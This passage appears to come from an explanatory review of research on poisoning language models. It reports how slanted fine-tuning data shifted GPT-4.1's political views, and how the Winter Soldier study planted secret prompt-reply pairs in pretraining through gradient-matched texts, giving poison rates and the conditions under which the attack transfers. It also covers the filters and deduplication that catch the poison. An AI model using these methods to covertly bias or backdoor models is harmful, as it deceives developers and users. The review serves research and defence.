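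Part of the change looks like a general loss of restraint, which other kinds of fine-tuning can also cause, rather than ideology. The right-leaning training raised the average extremity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.09 to 0.28 on 85 prompts that invited hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on 85 prompts that invited hard-left views. The effect was smaller in the open model Gemma 3, at about a fifth of the GPT-4.1 shift for the right-leaning data and half for the left-leaning data.

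A filter that judged these answers one at a time would be right to keep them all. The problem is that all 200 lean the same way. A reviewer could notice this by reading them together or counting the positions they take, but that would not catch every case. A balanced set of economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right, and 50 answers to workplace questions, written as ordinary consultant's advice, moved it left by about 90% as much as the left-leaning economics data did.

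Graham and colleagues suggest a test that takes little compute and that a developer can run before training. They put five examples from the dataset into the original model's prompt and look at how its answers change. This usually showed the direction of the later shift, but it understated the size and missed some subjects. It also failed to reproduce the hostility that follows fine-tuning on insecure code.

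Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data reduced the slant, though unevenly. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original model in all ten categories, while the right-leaning one differed in only two. In a web corpus, the planted answers would be far more diluted and mixed with answers from the other side. Graham and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so their results offer little evidence about whether a slant could survive those conditions.

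### A secret reply absent from a pretraining corpus

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining experiment meant to help the owner of a dataset find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret reply, both made of random tokens, and plants text that teaches a model to connect them. If a model later answers the prompt with the reply, it was almost certainly trained on the dataset. The planted text contains neither the prompt nor the reply as a sequence, so a developer who searched the corpus for either would find nothing.

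The method uses gradients, which show how training on a text would change each of a model's weights. The team took an already trained model, computed the gradient for the secret pair, and searched for other text with a similar gradient:

score = cos(gradient for the secret reply after the secret prompt, gradient for the poison text).

A score near 1 means that a training step on the poison would push the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on the secret itself. The resulting texts were inserted at random places in a corpus, and models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters were trained on it from scratch.

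To measure success, they checked whether each token of the secret reply was among the model's most probable predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has a 20/49,136 chance, or about 0.04%, of being in the top 20. For four secrets with one-token replies, the chance that all four are there is

(20 / 49,136)⁴ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The 360-million-parameter model reached a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ with 0.003% of its training tokens poisoned (about 150,000 of five billion), so it had probably learned all four secrets. In a test with one secret, 0.001% was still enough. The largest model reached 10⁻⁵⁵ on longer replies. The poisoned models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ noticeably from those of clean models. These p-values show that the effect is real, but they don't measure how often a model would write out the full reply.

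Unlike subliminal learning, this attack worked even though the new models started from different random weights. The attacker still needs the future model's tokeniser, a roughly similar architecture and enough computing power to train a model of their own. Poison made with a larger model worked better on a small model than poison made with one of the same size. Putting the secret prompt and reply directly into the corpus taught them more effectively than hiding them.

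Although the crafted texts did not reveal the secret, they were still easy to detect. The team ran a standard NVIDIA quality classifier on them, and it rated every one low quality. The texts contain nothing harmful, but they are jumbles of unrelated words because the search optimised only their effect on the weights. The team also tested a perplexity filter and reported an average of 8.6 for the texts. By the definition used earlier, that would make them more predictable than most ordinary prose, so the figure is almost certainly the average loss per token. The average perplexity would then be e^8.6, or about 5,400, and even the most fluent text, at 6.2, would have a perplexity of about 490. FineWeb pages had a median perplexity of 42 in the test of Poison Fountain, so a loose threshold would remove all the poison and very little else.

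Deduplication would also have weakened the attack. If the 0.003% covers all four secrets, the team had about 65,000 tokens of distinct poisoned text and used each text a little more than twice on average to reach 150,000 tokens.

Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make such texts less conspicuous, but their search did not require the text to be readable, and adding that requirement would leave fewer texts to choose from. They also did not post-train their models, and post-training erased most of the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models.
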